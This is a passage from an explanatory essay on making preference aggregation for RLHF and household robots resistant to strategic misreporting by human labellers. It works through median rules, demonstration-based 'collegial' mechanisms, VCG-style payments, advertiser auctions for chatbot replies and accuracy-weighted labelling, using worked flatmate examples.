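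This caution gives the middle labeller a reason to exaggerate. Suppose her true weight is 0.3. With the larger margin of error, honest answers get her a formality of 0, which is worth nothing to her. If she answers as consistently as somebody with a weight of 0.6 would, the lowest possible median rises to 0.2, and the policy sets formality to 1, which is worth 0.3 to her. Once the margin falls below 0.3, honest answers also get her a formality of 1.

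Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the system knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would be a dominant strategy. The policy would push each feature as far as possible in the direction of the median's sign, which in effect means taking a majority vote on whether there should be more or less of it. A labeller who reported the wrong sign could only push the feature away from what she wants. With a limited number of answers, the most she can expect to gain by lying is

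C · κᵢ · √((d + log(N/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this amount.

The factor κᵢ measures how badly person i's comparisons cover the features that any policy might produce. If Ana never compares two answers of different lengths, her weight on length remains almost unknown, and the bound is of little use. She cannot influence κᵢ, because it depends on the questions and not on how she answers them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes collecting feedback from strategic people as a problem of jointly choosing the incentives, the questions and the rule for combining answers. The questions belong on that list because, under the bound, a poor selection of comparisons leaves more room for lying.

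The other bound concerns welfare. If everyone is honest, average welfare per person falls short of the best possible by at most

C · √(d · log(N/δ) / N) + C · N · κ* · √((d + log(N/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures coverage in the same way as κᵢ, but only for the best policy, and for the person whose comparisons cover it worst. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the group grows. The second is the cost of not knowing people's weights exactly, and it grows with the group.

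Ignoring logarithms, going from 10 labellers to 100 divides the first term by about three but multiplies the second by ten. Keeping the second term from growing would take 100 times as many comparisons from each labeller, or 1,000 times as many in total. The method may need less data than this. With a single feature, errors in the individual estimates cannot shift the median by more than the largest of those errors, so the factor N may come from the proof and not from the method.

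The constant C is also large, because it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward and is about 150 when that reward is 5. The bounds are therefore better for judging how errors change with more people or data than for predicting how large the errors will be.

The first term has a more serious problem. The proof treats people's weights as random draws from one distribution and concludes that their median approaches their average in large groups. This is true of symmetrical distributions but not in general. Suppose nine people in ten give formality a weight of 0.1 and the tenth gives it −2. The average weight is −0.11, so total welfare is highest with as little formality as possible. But the median is 0.1, so the method makes the answers as formal as it can, and adding more labellers in the same proportions would not change this. As with vacuuming at night,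 the method overrides a few people who care a great deal. The claim that it approaches the best policy in large groups should therefore be limited to groups in which the median and average weights nearly agree.

### When features compete

Even with perfect data, the method gives people no reason to lie only if the system can set the average of each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. Formally, the feature averages that policies can achieve must fill a hyperrectangle, a rectangle in any number of dimensions. The robot that controls the lights, the heating and the music meets this condition, but one that divides an hour between the kitchen and the garden does not, because each extra minute in one place is a minute less in the other.

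In that case lying can pay again. Suppose three flatmates value an hour's work in each room as follows.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Median | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Garden | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The kitchen has the higher median, so the robot spends the hour there. Ana slightly prefers the garden. If she claims the kitchen is worth nothing to her, its median falls to 0.5 and the robot goes to the garden instead. She gains 0.1, and the total falls from 2.1 to 1.7. If the robot had two hours, it could spend one in each place, and Ana would gain nothing by lying.

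Features compete in this way whenever they draw on the same limited time, battery charge or money. They also compete in chatbots, since an answer can't be both very short and full of examples. The condition concerns averages over all the situations a system meets, so the system does not need complete freedom in each one. But if the same trade-off arises every time, as it does with the hour of housework, averaging does not remove it. The condition is plausible for independent settings, such as whether a chatbot uses metric units and British spelling, but much less plausible for general helpfulness. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted sets of policies and non-linear rewards to future work.

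Wojtowicz and colleagues (August 2026) remove the need for a rectangle by having people vote on questions instead of features. Each question offers two options, each of which can combine several features. The averages the system can achieve form a zonotope, a symmetrical shape with flat sides. A rectangle is the special case in which the two options in each question differ in only one feature. The researchers prove that any rule is strategyproof if it settles each question separately by counting votes and an extra vote for an option never reduces that option's chances. Majority voting meets both conditions, as does letting a randomly drawn person decide each question.

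If the three flatmates vote on where the robot should spend the hour, Ana and Cara choose the garden and Ben chooses the kitchen. Nobody has a reason to lie, but the total is 1.7, the same as Ana's lie produced under the median. Letting a randomly chosen flatmate decide gives about 1.83 on average. Votes don't show how strongly people feel, so a rule that counts them can miss the option with the highest total even when everyone is honest.

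The guarantee also depends on each question having only two options. If the hall were a third option for the robot's hour, and the flatmates could rank the three rooms in any order, Gibbard's theorem would apply again. It also applies to chatbots that search through many possible answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that their results hold only approximately if the chosen features leave out things that people care about.

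### Whether people would see that honesty pays

The original March 2025 version of *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contains no experiments, so it does not show how the median performs with real annotators. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of rules that match people with places or partners, notes that participants in laboratory experiments sometimes misreport their preferences even under strategyproof rules, where they cannot gain by it. Whether people tell the truth depends partly on whether they understand the rule.

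Strategyproofness still benefits people who do not think strategically. Under other rules, according to the same study, those who understand the system gain at the expense of those who are honest or poorly informed. In the flat, averaging would leave an honest Ana worse off if Cara knew how to exaggerate, but Cara's exaggeration would not affect the median.

The thermostat's median is also easy to explain, and Ana can check for herself that a lower report would not have made the room cooler. An annotator working with the Pessimistic Median of MLEs can't see the other annotators' confidence sets or check whether the model's features fill a rectangle, so she would have to trust the developer's claim that honest answers serve her best.

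## Learning from work that matters to the people doing it

A robot can also learn from behaviour that has consequences of its own, so that people don't have to trust a developer's claim that honesty benefits them. Ana's thermostat was a simple case, because a false report stopped helping her once it also set the temperature on her evenings alone. In their December paper, Fickinger and colleagues generalise this idea and call it a collegial mechanism. The robot watches people do work whose results must matter so much to them that they would lose more by misleading the robot than they would gain.

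### How much the work has to matter

In the formal version, person i chooses the demonstration τᵢ that maximises

β·Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))].

The first term is the reward from her own work, and the second is the reward she expects from the robot afterwards. The weight β can be thought of as repetition. If Ana chooses a dinner just for herself on ten evenings, and the robot then cooks once for the whole flat, β is 10.

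Let τ* be the demonstration she would give if she thought only of her own work, and let τ be a worse one. By giving τ, she loses β·(Rᵢ(τ*) − Rᵢ(τ)). She can gain at most the difference between the best and the worst things the robot might do later. If the robot's behaviour is always worth between 0 and M to her, that difference is at most M. So τ* serves her better than τ, whatever the others do, if

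β·(Rᵢ(τ*) − Rᵢ(τ)) > M.

When rewards are whole numbers, a worse demonstration earns at least 1 less, and the condition becomes β > M. When rewards can be any numbers but a worse demonstration always earns at least γ less, the condition becomes β > M/γ. These are the two main results of Fickinger and colleagues, who conclude that every mechanism is straightforward above these limits.

The conclusion holds for every mechanism because the argument does not depend on g, the procedure that turns demonstrations into behaviour. The robot may maximise the sum of the rewards, maximise the smallest of them, or use a rule that would otherwise encourage people to lie. Gibbard's theorems do not contradict this, because they assume that voters lose nothing by voting falsely.

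### Two gaps in the bound

The December paper states these results without proofs, and its definitions do not quite support them. Fickinger and colleagues define M as the highest reward for a single step, but the argument needs a limit on the total reward from the robot's actions, which can be as high as T times M over T steps.

An invented example shows the difference. Three flatmates, Ana, Ben and Cara, each demonstrate an hour of work. The robot counts the room where each person finishes as a vote, then works for an hour in the winning room, breaking ties at random. Each minute of work is worth 3 to Ana in the hall, 2 in the kitchen and 0 in the garden, so M is 3. Let β be 4, which satisfies the published condition. Ben finishes in the kitchen and Cara in the garden.

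If Ana spends the whole hour in the hall, the three rooms tie, and the robot's hour is worth (180 + 120 + 0)/3 = 100 to her on average. If she moves to the kitchen for the last minute, the kitchen wins and the robot's hour is worth 120 to her. She gains 20 and loses only 4 × 1 = 4 by spending that minute in the kitchen. But if Ben and Cara had both finished in the garden, she could not have changed the result and should have stayed in the hall. She therefore has no dominant strategy. The condition β > M is safe only if M limits the reward for the whole hour, which would make M 180 here.

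The definition of γ has the same fault. It compares the best single step with the next best, but two complete demonstrations can differ by less than that. Suppose an hour in the garden were worth almost as much to Ana as an hour in the kitchen, and the hall were locked. She would lose very little by swapping the kitchen for the garden, however much she preferred the hall. Both quantities have to refer to complete demonstrations.

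The other gap concerns ties. If Ana likes the hall and the kitchen equally, she loses nothing by finishing in either, and no value of β changes that. If Ben votes for the garden, she should finish in whichever of the two rooms Cara does. Either choice is honest, since both rooms are her favourites, but her best choice depends on Cara's. Such ties are common in longer tasks because people can often do the same chores in a different order. If a robot treats that order as meaningful, people can influence the robot by changing the order, at no loss to themselves.

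Both gaps can be repaired. Measuring M and γ over whole demonstrations closes the first, and the second does limited harm if the robot ignores details that people don't care about. But the repaired condition can be very demanding, because the possible gain grows with the length of the robot's work, while a person may still lose little by taking a single false step.

### What a smaller β achieves

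The bound has to hold for the worst possible mechanism. Under an ordinary rule, a much smaller β can remove most of the temptation. Fickinger and colleagues show this for a vote among three people on three options, with ties broken at random and each person's values for the options adding up to 1.

Let a be the value of Ana's favourite and b the value of her second choice. Voting for her second choice can help her only if the other two voters split between her second and third choices. If they agree, their option wins however she votes, and if one of them backs her favourite, an honest vote makes it win. When they split, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes that option win, worth b.

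If she only announces her vote, β is zero and she deserts her favourite when b > 1/3. If β is 1, she also lives with the option she demonstrates. Deserting is then worth b + b and honesty a + 1/3, so she deserts only when 2b > a + 1/3. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, she would desert her favourite in an announced vote, because 0.4 is more than 1/3, but not in a demonstrated one, because 2b is 0.8 and a + 1/3 is about 0.83.

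The share of preferences that give somebody a reason to lie falls from 1/3 in an announced vote to 1/9 in a demonstrated one. For people who value their third choice at 0, the favourite is worth between 1/2 and 1. They abandon it in an announced vote if it is worth less than 2/3, which covers a third of that range, but in a demonstrated vote only if it is worth less than 5/9, which covers a ninth. The proportions are the same for people who give their third choice some value, because both boundaries are straight lines through the point at which all three options are worth 1/3. The summer paper gives the reduction as 1/9, apparently by mistake, since 1/3 − 1/9 is 2/9.

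The same calculation for any β gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β), or about 1.6% when β is 10. The share never reaches zero, because some people will always be almost indifferent between their first and second choices. These shares treat all possible preferences as equally likely, and real groups may have many more people who are nearly indifferent. The shares also don't measure harm, because a three-way tie gives the group a total of exactly 1 on average, and Ana's desertion can raise or lower that total, depending on how much the others like her second choice.

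When people can lie by small amounts, a larger β makes the lie smaller. In another invented version of the example with Ana, who likes 18 degrees, and Ben, who likes 22, the robot watches what each sets when home alone, and sets the average when both are in. Each spends β evenings alone for every shared one. If Ben is honest, Ana does best by setting the temperature 4/(4β + 1) degrees too low when she is alone. That is 4 degrees with no evenings alone, as before, and 0.8 with one. If both are strategic, there is an equilibrium in which each exaggerates by 1/β degrees. The robot still sets 20, and with ten evenings alone for every shared one, the settings it sees are within a tenth of a degree of what each person likes.

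No finite β makes them perfectly honest on a dial that turns smoothly, because a small enough lie does them almost no harm. If the dial moves in whole degrees from 15 to 30, a β of 6 makes honesty a dominant strategy for both. The general condition requires a β above 144, the largest loss Ana could suffer from any temperature on the dial. That bound therefore doesn't help much in deciding how much a particular task has to matter, and designers would do better to work out the condition for the rule they intend to use.

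### Watching for longer

In the summer paper, the same researchers studied what they called a bandit apprentice game. (In machine learning, a bandit is a problem of choosing repeatedly among options of uncertain value.) Each person chooses an option T times and receives the result each time. The robot then chooses once for the whole group.

Suppose Ana's favourite dinner is worth 10 to her and her second favourite 8. Each false choice costs her at least 2, and the robot's final choice can bring her at most 10, so more than five false choices can never pay. This limit stays the same however long the robot watches. In general, if R* is the value of her favourite and Δ the gap to the next best option, any plan in which she chooses truthfully less than a share q of the time does worse than complete honesty, provided that

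T > R* / ((1 − q)·Δ).

To ensure that at least 90% of Ana's choices are truthful, the robot has to watch for more than 10/(0.1 × 2) = 50 evenings. This calculation assumes that the other people's choices don't depend on Ana's. It would change if Ben could reward her for lying during that time by choosing dinners she likes.

Five false choices might still be enough to mislead a robot that overreacts to them. A better rule counts the dinner each person chose most often as that person's single vote. Ana then has to choose falsely at least half the time to change her vote. If no favourite is worth more than C and every gap is at least ε, she loses at least ε·T/2 by doing so. When T > 2C/ε, that loss is more than she can gain. In the example, eleven evenings are enough. The rule is not a dictatorship and works with any number of options, although people with two equal favourites can still choose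 between them strategically.

The experiment on β's effect is less informative. Fickinger and colleagues returned to the simulated grid in which the second person computes a demonstration to offset the first's, and added the reward from the demonstration itself to the program's goal. The first person was always honest. Once β rose above about 100, the second had reason to be honest too, and total welfare from the robot's behaviour increased significantly.

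The figure of 100 means little outside this experiment. The program weighed the manipulator's own reward against the squared distance between her demonstration's feature counts and her target, rather than against her reward from the robot. For a demonstration twice as long, the reward roughly doubles while the squared distance roughly quadruples, so the threshold would change. Still, the result shows that the principle can work in a task with many steps, at least for a simulated manipulator.

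### Why honest favourites are not enough

People who care only about their own work show the robot only what they like best. That is often enough when the robot serves one person. The summer paper proves that if she chooses her best option more often than any other, a robot that repeats her most common choice loses only a limited amount in total, however long it runs. With several people, the loss can keep growing in proportion to the running time, even if everyone is honest.

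Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three options, presented here as dinners.

| | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Worth to Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Ana always cooks curry for herself and Ben always cooks soup. Pasta has the highest total value for the two of them, but neither ever makes it, so the robot has no evidence that pasta is a good compromise.

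A high β can make this worse, because it discourages helpful teaching as well as lying. In the office-supplies example, Ana gave up 0.02 on her own items to show the robot that she was nearly indifferent, and gained 4.1 from its later work. With β above 205, she would have lost more from the sacrifice than she gained, so she would have made two staples and the robot would have gone on to make 90 more. The weight that protects a robot from several people with conflicting wishes can therefore also keep it from learning what they would otherwise have gladly shown it.

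### Getting a full ranking out of people

To learn about compromises, the robot can control which choices count. Fickinger and colleagues propose an algorithm for N people and M options, where M now stands for the number of options and no longer for a limit on rewards. It works as follows:

1. In each round, every person in turn chooses an option.
2. If the person has not chosen that option before, the robot lets them have it and adds 1/t to the option's score, where t is the number of the round. A repeated choice brings no reward and no score.
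3. After each round, the robot may stop, with a probability of 1 − 1/2^(1/M), and carry out an option picked at random.
4. If it has not stopped after M rounds, it carries out one of the options, each with a probability in proportion to its score.

The probability in the third step makes the chance of getting through all M rounds exactly one half. With three dinners, the robot has about a 21% chance of stopping after each round. People have a reason to choose their favourite first and work down their list, because they would rather have good things sooner and the process may end after any round. The robot thus learns each person's whole ranking from their choices.

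The scores come from a voting rule in *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015), which studies how to choose well when voters rank the options but do not say how strongly they feel. The paper judges such rules by their distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total welfare and the welfare the rule achieves. With M options, this rule's distortion grows no faster than a constant times √(M log M), an expression that equals about 21 for 100 options. Picking one of 100 options at random has a distortion of 100, because everybody might care only about the same option.

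No rule that uses only rankings can do much better. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the distortion of any such rule is at least of the order of √M, even if the rule can choose at random. Suppose 100 people choose among 100 options and form ten groups of ten, each with a different favourite. In nine of the groups, people are almost indifferent and value every option at about 0.01. In the tenth, they value their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0. That favourite has a total value of 10.9, and any other option has 0.9. The rule cannot identify the tenth group from the rankings, and it must give at least one of the ten favourites a chance of 10% or less. In the worst case, that is the tenth group's favourite, and the expected total is at most about 1.9, less than a fifth of the best total.

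The guarantee covers the worst case with large numbers of options and can provide no benefit in a small example. If the flatmates choose honestly among the three dinners above, curry and soup each score 1⅓, from one person's first round and the other's last, and pasta scores 1. Pasta is the best compromise but becomes the least likely dinner, with a chance of about 30%. The expected total is 0.661, slightly below the 0.667 that the flatmates would get from a robot that picked at random without watching them.

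The algorithm as printed also lets a person gain by leaving an option unscored. In the third round, Ana is supposed to choose soup, which is worth nothing to her. If she repeats curry instead, she loses nothing. Soup then gets no score from her, so the other dinners have a larger share of the total score. This raises her expected reward from 0.327 to 0.36 if the robot reaches the stage where it uses the scores. The simplest fix is to let people choose only options they have not yet had, so that everyone scores every option once.

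With that repair, nobody could gain by giving a false ranking even if people only announced their rankings and never did any work, because moving a better dinner up the list can only help. Umang Bhaskar, Varsha Dani and Abheek Ghosh showed in 2018 that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can lower the distortion by more than a constant factor. The work in the algorithm is therefore a way of collecting rankings and does not improve the guarantee. It also makes Ana spend evenings on dinners she likes less. If the process runs to the end, she has had one evening each of curry, pasta and soup, worth 1.0 in total, when three evenings of curry would have been worth 1.8. With 100 dinners, she would have to eat nearly all of them.

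The guarantee also assumes that each person's values add up to 1. If instead each person's favourite is worth 1 and their least favourite 0, the best guarantee for a strategyproof rule weakens to the order of M^(2/3).

### When too little is at stake

A collegial mechanism works only if people get most of what they want from their own work. If an hour of Ana's work and an hour of the robot's are worth the same to her, a β of 10 means she produces ten elevenths of the reward and the robot one eleventh. A robot that watches her for one hour and then works for a thousand has a β of one thousandth. As a robot becomes more useful, its users can gain more by misleading it, and the incentive from their own work is less likely to be enough to keep them honest.

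Recommendation systems illustrate the problem. In a model from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), each click on a film the user likes is worth 1 to her, so she loses something by skipping one. A strategic user may still skip it to change what the platform offers later, and she gains overall if this brings her two better films. Similarly, *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* mentions a listener who plays a song she doesn't much like to hear more by the same artist. Cen and colleagues' results with their music player are consistent with this, since listeners changed their behaviour when they could lose only a few minutes of music.

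Paid annotators have even less at stake. The labeller who gained by misreporting in the example from Kleine Buening and colleagues did not have to use either of the outputs she compared, so her β was zero. A developer could instead learn from people who use a model's answers in their own work, for instance by recording which of two drafts an office worker sends to a client. Choosing a bad draft would then harm her own work. But her choice might also influence a system with millions of users, so somebody with strong opinions about that system could still be willing to send one client a worse draft.

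Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have stayed out of trouble if it had read people's work accounts instead of an anonymous Twitter feed, because people have more to lose by being obscene at work. They are probably right about obscenity, but the deterrent there is colleagues and employers, who punish what they can see and dislike. It would also discourage honest but unpopular opinions, and it would hardly affect a worker who politely exaggerated a respectable one. The proofs rely on a different deterrent, which is that the false demonstration is worse by the person's own standards.

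Methods that add up rewards inferred from demonstrations also assume that people want from the robot what they want from their own work. Ana may love gardening and hate washing up. She spends her free hour in the garden and would like a robot to wash up in that time. Her demonstration is honest, but a robot using such a method will take over the gardening, the one chore she wanted to keep. A related difficulty arises when employees demonstrate a task for somebody else's benefit. A cleaner who wants to get home early has a lot at stake in her work, but the robot may learn from her to leave the corners of a room uncleaned.

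Feigned need is harder to discourage in this way than a false preference, because holding back can save effort. In the example of Ana and Ben, pretending left Ana slightly worse off when one observed week was followed by one week of help (β = 1), but better off when it was followed by two (β = 1/2). Those figures left out effort. If each task Ana completes is worth 1 to her but takes effort equivalent to 0.9, spoiling just over two tasks loses her only a little over 0.2, while a week of the robot's help is worth 10 instead of the 0.8 she gets from her own work. The robot would have to watch her for about 46 weeks for each week of help before she was better off being honest. People who lose little from mistakes are also often the ones who need help least, such as a flatmate who can easily catch up later. The gradual rule described earlier would be a better starting point than relying on what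 people lose from mistakes, because it reduces what Ana can gain from each spoiled task.

### Later approaches

Fickinger and colleagues have not revised the December paper, and nobody appears to have tested a collegial mechanism with real people or published a corrected version of the paper's bounds. The paper also leaves open whether insisting on complete honesty is a mistake. Andrew Kephart and Vincent Conitzer explained in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Reporting Costs* (2016) that when false reports cost something, the best rule may be one under which some people misreport. In the thermostat example with evenings alone, both flatmates exaggerate, but their exaggerations cancel out and the shared temperature is right.

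More recent research on strategic feedback has mostly sought honesty by other means. Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on the rule for combining answers rather than on what people give up to give them. They prove that as annotators' choices become more decisive, the behaviour produced by pooled RLHF approaches that of a random dictatorship exponentially fast, provided no question is a close call for any annotator. People are more likely to choose decisively when they care about the results, so work with real stakes might help under these rules too, though nobody has shown this.

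*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) also seeks to deter lying through a loss to the liar, but it proposes imposing that loss artificially, by charging each labeller for the harm her answers do to the others. The charge can be set to match what she could gain by lying, whereas the natural loss from a false demonstration depends on how much the work matters to the person doing it. Somebody must also have the authority to collect the charge.

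## Payments, credits and quotas

If people lose too little by misleading a robot, its designer can charge them for their effect on others. The best-known pricing rule is Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG), which the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed in separate papers between 1961 and 1973. Under VCG, the robot picks the plan with the highest total reported value, then charges each person whatever the others lose because that person took part.

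### A price for changing the outcome

In an invented example, three flatmates choose between two plans for the robot's Saturday. In money terms, plan A is worth 6 to Ana and nothing to the others, while plan B is worth 4 to Ben, 3 to Cara and nothing to Ana. If everyone is honest, plan B wins by 7 to 6.

| | Best total for the others without this person | Others' total under plan B | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
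| Ana | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Cara | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Without Ben, plan A would have won by 6 to 3. Because he takes part, Ana loses 6 and Cara gains 3, so he pays the difference of 3. By the same rule, Cara pays 2. Ana pays nothing because her taking part doesn't change the outcome.

If Ana claims that plan A is worth 8 to her, it wins, but she pays 7, the value Ben and Cara lose, for a plan worth only 6 to her. Ben can't save money by understating his value, because his payment depends only on what the others report. If he claims less than 3, he pays nothing but loses the plan he wanted.

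In general, person i's payoff under VCG is

vᵢ(x) + Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(x) − hᵢ,

where x is the chosen plan, vᵢ is her true value for it, the vⱼ are the values the others report, and hᵢ is the best total the others could have had without her. She cannot influence hᵢ. She therefore wants the robot to maximise the sum of the first two terms, which it does if she reports honestly. Honesty is a dominant strategy, and the robot still chooses the plan with the highest total value. Gibbard's theorems do not rule this out because they cover choices without payments.

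### Where the money goes

The 5 that Ben and Cara pay cannot simply go back to the flat. If the robot divides it equally, each flatmate gets 1.67. Ana can now claim that plan A is worth 6.9 to her. Plan B still wins, but Ben's payment rises to 3.9 and Cara's to 2.9. Ana's share of the money rises to 2.27, so she gains 0.60 by lying about a plan she knew would lose.

If the money leaves the flat, the flatmates keep only 2 of the 7 that plan B is worth to them. Tossing a coin between the plans would have given them 6.5 on average. VCG finds the better plan, but here the flatmates lose far more in payments than they gain from the better choice. An outsider who keeps the money, such as the robot's manufacturer, also profits from their disagreements.

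Ruggiero Cavallo showed in *Optimal Decision-Making with Minimal Waste* (2006) that some of the money can safely be returned. Each person gets an equal share of the smallest amount the robot could have collected, given every report that person might have made. In the flat, Ben gets back 1, Cara gets 0.67 and Ana gets nothing, so 3.33 still has to leave the group. Fickinger and colleagues mention another payment rule, the expected externality mechanism, which charges each person for the effect of their report on the others, averaged over everything the others might want. All the money can then stay in the group. However, honesty is the best choice only for people who expect the others to be honest, and the robot has to know in advance how likely each value is.

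Collusion is a more serious weakness. If Ben and Cara each claim that plan B is worth 7 to them, it would still win with either claim removed, so neither pays anything. They could do this even if plan B were worth only 1 to each of them, and the group's total value would then fall from 6 to 2. They have to trust each other, because if Cara honestly reports 1, Ben has to pay 5 for something worth 1 to him. Flatmates have plenty of time to build that trust, and on a website that doesn't check identities, one person can make both claims from two accounts.

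VCG also measures how much people want something by what they would pay for it. If Ana can afford only 2, she has to claim 2 even if she badly needs plan A. Plan B then wins, and Ben and Cara pay nothing. Payments discourage feigned need, but with a similar drawback. In the earlier example with ten household tasks, the robot's help was worth two tasks a week to Ana and four to Ben. If Ana spoiled enough tasks to look needier than Ben, she would get the robot but pay the equivalent of four tasks for help worth two. If she is honest, Ben gets the robot but has to pay the equivalent of two tasks, even though he is the one who has trouble managing alone.

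### Charging for influence on a language model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to groups, such as the departments of a company, that share the cost of training one language model. Each group reports a reward function and its number of members. The developer then trains the model to maximise the members' total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Each group pays the amount by which its participation lowers the rest of this objective, which is the other groups' total reward minus the penalty.

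Without payments, a group nearly always gains by lying. Sun and colleagues prove that it benefits from understating the value of its least favourite answer, whatever the others report, if it places some value on every answer and does not value them all equally. They also prove that, for the usual penalties, any payment rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy can differ from theirs only by amounts that do not depend on the group's own report. A developer who wants to guarantee that honesty is dominant therefore has little freedom to choose a more convenient charge.

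Calculating the payment takes a lot of computation because the developer has to know what the model would have been like without each group, so ten groups require ten additional training runs. To reduce this, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final model with versions saved during the main run, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the additional runs early, which can produce negative payments. The method also depends on an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so it does not work for MaxMin-RLHF, which favours whoever is worst off.

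They tested the rule on versions of the language model Llama 2, with two simulated groups. In the first test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the second, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other cared about their general quality. A group that exaggerated its size, or marked down what the other group liked, got a model it preferred but paid more than it gained. The theory already guarantees this when the developer picks the best model from a fixed list, as in these tests. The more informative finding is that, without the charge, these simple lies would have benefited the group that told them.

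Retraining is too slow for a system that answers millions of questions. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) consider advertisers who pay to influence a chatbot's replies in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*. Ordinary VCG guarantees honesty only if the system finds the best possible reply, or the best possible mixture of replies, rather than an approximation. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, generates a limited number of candidate replies. Each advertiser reports how much it values each candidate, and the system picks one at random, giving higher probabilities to candidates with higher total value and to those the original chatbot would have been likely to produce. The payments match these probabilities exactly, so honesty is a dominant strategy however few candidates there are.

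An invented example with two candidate replies shows how the payment works. Without the advertiser, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. The first is worth 1 to the advertiser because it mentions the company, and the second is worth nothing.

| Claimed value of the first reply | Chance of that reply | Payment | Advertiser's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 (true) | 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
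| 3 | 95% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Exaggerating makes the mention almost certain, but the payment rises faster than its value to the advertiser.

Soumalias and colleagues ran 1,250 simulations, each with a user's question and two fictional advertisers. With 20 candidate replies, the output came close to their estimate of what a fully trained model would produce. The user neither reports nor pays anything. The user's only protection is the preference for replies that the original chatbot would have given, and the platform sets its strength.

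Both schemes require people to put numbers on what they want. The method in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) needs only comparisons between pairs of options, as in RLHF. It estimates each person's costs from that person's answers alone and computes VCG payments from the estimates. The most a person can gain by lying is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

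In their test case, an electricity company pays households to change their heating when power is scarce, and each household suffers discomfort when its rooms are not at the right temperature. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons per household, a household that overstated its discomfort gained up to 0.22 if the company paid what each one claimed to need, but no more than 0.03 under VCG. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the company may still lose money under VCG, because the payments are not guaranteed to balance.

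Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives often impractical in RLHF, so they look for rules that work without them. But developers already pay annotators and could vary the pay. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes that pay for honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check them against. In one of these, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict everyone else's, and they earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Such schemes suit annotators who mainly want to be paid, but someone who wants to change how the model behaves may be willing to give up the bonus.

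### Influence as the reward

A developer can also reward people with influence. In Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, labellers state how likely it is that the first of two answers is the better one. The developer averages their reports, giving some labellers more weight than others, and trains the model on the result. Customers' reactions later show which answer was better, with 1 standing for the first and 0 for the second, and each labeller's weight changes as follows:

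new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α sets how fast weights fall. Everybody's weight falls, but that of accurate labellers falls more slowly.

Squaring the error makes honesty worthwhile. A labeller who believes that the first answer has a 60% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.24 if she says 60%, and 0.40 if she says 100%. Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage exaggeration. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, describe a rule that sets the weight at 1 for errors up to 0.2, 0.5 for errors up to 0.5, and 0 for larger errors. Under this rule, the same labeller expects a weight of 0.3 if she says 60%, and 0.6 if she says 80% or more.

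The proof of honesty assumes that people want to maximise their total weight over the whole period. That fits someone whose pay or reputation depends on her weight, but someone who wants a particular outcome might build up weight by answering honestly and then use it for a lie. With the settings of one of the 2024 simulations (five labellers, 100 rounds and 50 questions per round), α is about 0.12, so a single maximally wrong answer reduces a labeller's weight by at most 0.24%.

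Whether other rules are truthful also depends on what people want. Choosing the median of the reported temperatures gives people no reason to lie if they want the result to be close to their favourite. But Hao and Duan show that labellers who want their own report to be the median will all move towards the same answer, which may be nobody's honest opinion.

The scheme also needs a correct answer. The 2026 version focuses on questions such as whether a road is congested, which road sensors can settle later. No later evidence can show whether 18 or 22 degrees was the right temperature for Ana and Ben. If the developer treats what most customers prefer as the correct answer, as the 2024 version permits, labellers who speak for a minority will lose influence even if they are honest. In the 2026 experiments, the system came to rely on the most accurate worker more than 90% of the time, which is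 useful for finding an expert but not for finding a compromise between people who want different things.

### A fixed number of urgent requests

A robot that serves the same people for a long time can discourage lying without charging them money. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, link many similar decisions and require each person's reports across them to match the frequencies expected from honest people. If three requests in ten are normally urgent, each person may call only three in ten of their requests urgent. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the losses caused by incentives to lie become negligible as the number of linked decisions grows.

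In an invented example, Ana and Ben each make one request an evening for ten evenings, and the robot can help only one of them each time. Three of each person's requests, on random evenings, are urgent and worth 5, and the other seven are routine and worth 1. The robot helps whoever calls their request urgent, and tosses a coin if both or neither do.

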